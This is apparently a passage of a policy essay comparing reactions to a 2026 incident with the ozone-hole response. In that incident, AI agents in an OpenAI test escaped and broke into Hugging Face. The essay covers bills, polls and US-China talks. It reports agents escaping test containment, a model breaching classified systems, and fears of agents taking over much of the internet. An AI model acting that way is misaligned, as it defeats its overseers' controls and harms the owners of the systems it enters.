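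Many Americans already feared this kind of event. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an autumn poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and one-third saw a high risk of human extinction. But half said AI was good for them personally. People can believe that AI will break into a company's computers without expecting to be harmed themselves, whereas skin cancer is easier to see as a personal threat.

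The biggest difference is that AI has no negotiation like the one on ozone. Regroup Playbook cites an internal UN report finding that almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September 2026 raised AI. Their proposals differed: Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, Germany mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Austria an instrument on autonomous weapons. Ozone negotiators also disagreed in 1986, but they were arguing over how much to cut the same few chemicals, and they were working to a set date.

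### From July to December 2026

The main political events after OpenAI's admission were these:

- 23 July: Two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On the same day Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on transparency, audits and incident reports.
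- 24 to 27 July: Large technology companies urged the government not to ban models with public weights, and dozens of AI companies formed an alliance to build open AI tools for cyber defence. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter.
- 3 September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities.
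- 10 September: Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless".
- Mid-September: Senators discussed a legal "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The House went home to campaign, although more than 100 Democrats had asked its speaker to cancel the recess.
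- Late September: Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).
- 29 September: Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 November: Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027.
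- 19 November: Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen.
- Early December: Lawmakers still had no consensus on what a federal AI law should contain, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

The Accord is voluntary. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that it relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, and that Trump called it "morally binding". DuPont's promise to give up CFCs if they proved harmful was similarly voluntary.

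### Reactions and work already under way

The Kill Switch Act was plainly a reaction to the intrusion, since Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. They may have had some of the text ready, because two days is little time to write a bill. OpenAI's pauses in training and testing were also a reaction to the intrusion.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June, before the intrusion, so it was not the reaction it appears to be. Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews of new models also came before the intrusion. Andrea Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal and runs a campaign group, explained in the magazine Persuasion that month that the order followed Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks. California had passed its own law on frontier developers in September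 2025, which requires them to report serious safety incidents.

The intrusion's role in the Accord is harder to judge. The Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission but less than three weeks after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down, which several rival chief executives had endorsed. Amodei had reasons besides the intrusion and might have written something similar without it. The intrusion probably influenced the Accord mainly by frightening people inside the companies, who then alarmed everyone else.

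The same is largely true of the talks with China. The Straits Times describes runaway agents as a shared concern that became prominent after OpenAI's disclosures. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had also announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. A separate dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

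The November meeting produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but neither government put it in a written statement. It extends a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. An attack on a company's servers during a test has little to do with either agreement.

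### What the polls can show

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

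These figures come from two months after the intrusion, and worry about AI had been rising before it. Fauchet cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. Pew asked about jobs and AP-NORC about speed, so the two surveys cannot show what the intrusion changed. The same question, put to an equally large sample in June, could have revealed a shift of more than about four points:

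√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1

(AP-NORC reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for its own survey, and comparing two surveys combines their margins.) Studies of public opinion about the ozone hole have the same gap.

Election results are even harder to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But someone angry about the electricity a local data centre uses and someone afraid of runaway agents would have given the same answer.

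Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's survey, 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. That leaves room for a cross-party vote like the Senate's on ozone in 1987, unless party leaders make AI a test of party loyalty first.

### Whether a warning brings restraint

AI safety campaigners call an event like the intrusion a "warning shot", meaning one in which an AI system does real damage, but little enough that people can still learn from it. They disagree with other observers, and sometimes with one another, about whether people would learn.

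On the hopeful view, the July intrusion shifted the burden of proof onto AI companies. Before it, a company could say that its tests and isolated environments would contain a dangerous model, and a critic could only reply that they might not. Branch argues that companies can no longer rely on that defence, so Congress should replace voluntary practices with enforceable standards. Reluctant politicians would also have an excuse to change their minds. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt frontier development, told the Associated Press that he expects the case for leaving developers alone to "break dramatically".

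Some evidence supports this. Hawley and Moran are Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to look into the causes of incidents as they happen. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped that the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Nat Purser, who lobbies for compulsory audits, was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged.

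The pessimistic argument is that an event alone does not determine how people interpret it. Within three days of OpenAI's admission, companies were organising against a ban on open models. Their argument that defenders needed those models too was respectable, but it turned an accident with AI into a reason to distribute more of it. Campaigners for restraint had no comparable coalition ready, whereas American environmental groups already had a lawsuit against EPA when they began using the picture of the ozone hole in 1986.

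Repetition may also make people less afraid. If OpenAI is right and such attacks become common, each will get less news coverage than the last, and companies will learn to accept them as a normal part of business. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects something like this in warfare. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he said that deadly mistakes would happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

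Congress could also fail to act in time. By 16 September, its chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That was less than two weeks after the alarm peaked.

By December, optimists could point to bills, a caucus and a voluntary accord, while pessimists could point to the lack of any binding federal limit. It is too early to tell who is right. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 22 months after the *New York Times* map, and fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI's admission. If a new Congress whose members campaigned partly on AI passes nothing enforceable in 2027, the pessimists will have a much stronger case.

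### An event that advertises the product

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 made CFCs look more dangerous but no more useful as refrigerants, and nobody wanted a larger hole. A spectacular AI attack would make AI look both more dangerous and more powerful, and some of the people watching would want that power.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that a government values a product at 100 and expects it to do 80 of damage, in whatever units it likes. It will allow the product:

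100 − 80 = 20

A discovery raises the expected damage to 120. If the product is a CFC, its value stays the same and the government bans it:

100 − 120 = −20

If the product is an AI model that has just broken into a well-defended company, officials may raise their estimate of its value too, say to 150, and carry on:

150 − 120 = 30

Much of that 150 comes from being ahead of a rival. Suppose that the models are worth only 40 to each government if both have them, and that each bears the full damage whoever builds them:

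- only one builds: 150 − 120 = 30 for the builder, −120 for the other
- both build: 40 − 120 = −80 each
- neither builds: 0 each

Each government does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. The event has made an agreement more valuable, because an agreement would now prevent more damage. It has also raised the reward for breaking one from 20 to 30. A government's reaction will therefore depend a good deal on whether it thinks its rival can be held to a promise.

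Trump did not seem to think that one discovery could do for AI what the ozone hole did. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he resisted slowing AI development because he feared that China would gain an advantage. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that people had to be careful with it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* contrasts these remarks with Xi's appeal at the same gathering for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

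His administration had already treated a dangerous model as a national asset. In Miotti's account, a general confirmed that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. Miotti wants a ban on superintelligence and had reason to choose a frightening example. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, officials used export controls to bar foreigners from using it, and Anthropic had to disable both models. The government's concern was partly safety, but by barring foreign users, officials also treated the model as worth having.

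Military competition creates a similar pressure. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that sees a rival's agents take over a network in days may conclude that it needs faster agents of its own.

Some evidence points the other way. The people best placed to profit from the advertisement were among those who asked for a slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman agreed on the need to slow down, but that putting this into practice is harder. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow development. Just under half of the adults in AP-NORC's survey thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, far fewer than wanted the government to keep AI under control.

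A technological lead can also make a government more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he is right about the lead, an event that made China seem closer to catching up would make American restraint less likely, no matter how dangerous it also made AI seem.

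Trump had opposed restrictions before July, so the intrusion did not cause his refusal, but it did not change it either. It is difficult to find a government or company that sped up because of this attack. The American government and the AI companies kept working on more capable systems, but they would have done that anyway.

### The cost of waiting for a discovery

A supporter of limits might still decide to wait, on the theory that the next event will be worse and therefore more persuasive. One objection is that it may be too late by then. If governments again took 22 months from a shocking picture to a signed treaty, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow in the meantime by a factor of:

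doubling every seven months: 2^(22/7) ≈ 9

doubling every four months: 2^(22/4) ≈ 45

By the time governments signed rules, AI systems would no longer resemble the ones that had frightened them. Perrigo notes that people in the industry generally think models with public weights are three to six months behind the kind that attacked Hugging Face. If so, anyone might be able to download a model with comparable abilities by early 2027, and nobody could recall the copies.

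The next event could also do too much damage to serve as a warning. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaves no better than those in July could take control of much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, and his company benefits when people believe that AI is powerful. Still, waiting for an accident makes sense only if it will be serious enough to change minds but mild enough to survive, and nobody can control how severe it will be.

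It may also be unclear whether AI caused the event. In the autumn of 2026 the American aviation authority ordered its longest nationwide halt to departures since 2001, which affected as many as 1.5 million passengers. According to Regroup Playbook, some commentators blamed a new AI traffic-planning tool, while the transportation secretary blamed maintenance on an old telephone line. Everyone could picture an empty sky, but people could not agree that AI had anything to do with it. Scientists settled the cause of the ozone hole by flying instruments into it, whereas investigators of an AI accident may have only the records of a company that expects to be sued.

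Ambiguity is most dangerous between rival states. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington could assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack if American AI agents strayed into sensitive Chinese systems. The new incident channel might help, but the financier Stephen Wu points out that its value depends on whether the text defines an incident and who answers at each end.

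Even a clear event can lead the public to a poor remedy. In the 1970s Americans gave up spray cans but kept their air conditioners. Data centres could become a similar target in AI policy, because voters can see them and vote against one nearby. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. A few days later the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect other customers from data centres' energy costs, while bills on frontier safety remained pending. Fewer data centres would mean less computing power, so the measures have some bearing on safety. But a developer can build in another state, and neither the ballot measures nor the Senate bill would check what a model can do.

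A scandal at Nvidia that same month also diverted attention. The chipmaker's chief executive had been close to a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and Congress turned to stricter controls on chip sales. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such controls might slow Chinese developers, but American companies could still run the kind of test that went wrong in July.

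Haste can cause trouble in AI safety bills as well. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the September draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so a weak federal standard could have left the public with less protection than some states already offered. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it might not cover the Hugging Face attack that inspired it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released and began inside such a test, though a lawyer could argue that it took place outside the test once the agents had escaped.

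Congress could correct this later, just as governments rewrote the Montreal Protocol's schedule twice before its first cut was due. Lieu is already drafting another bill, which covers testing, auditing and disclosure.
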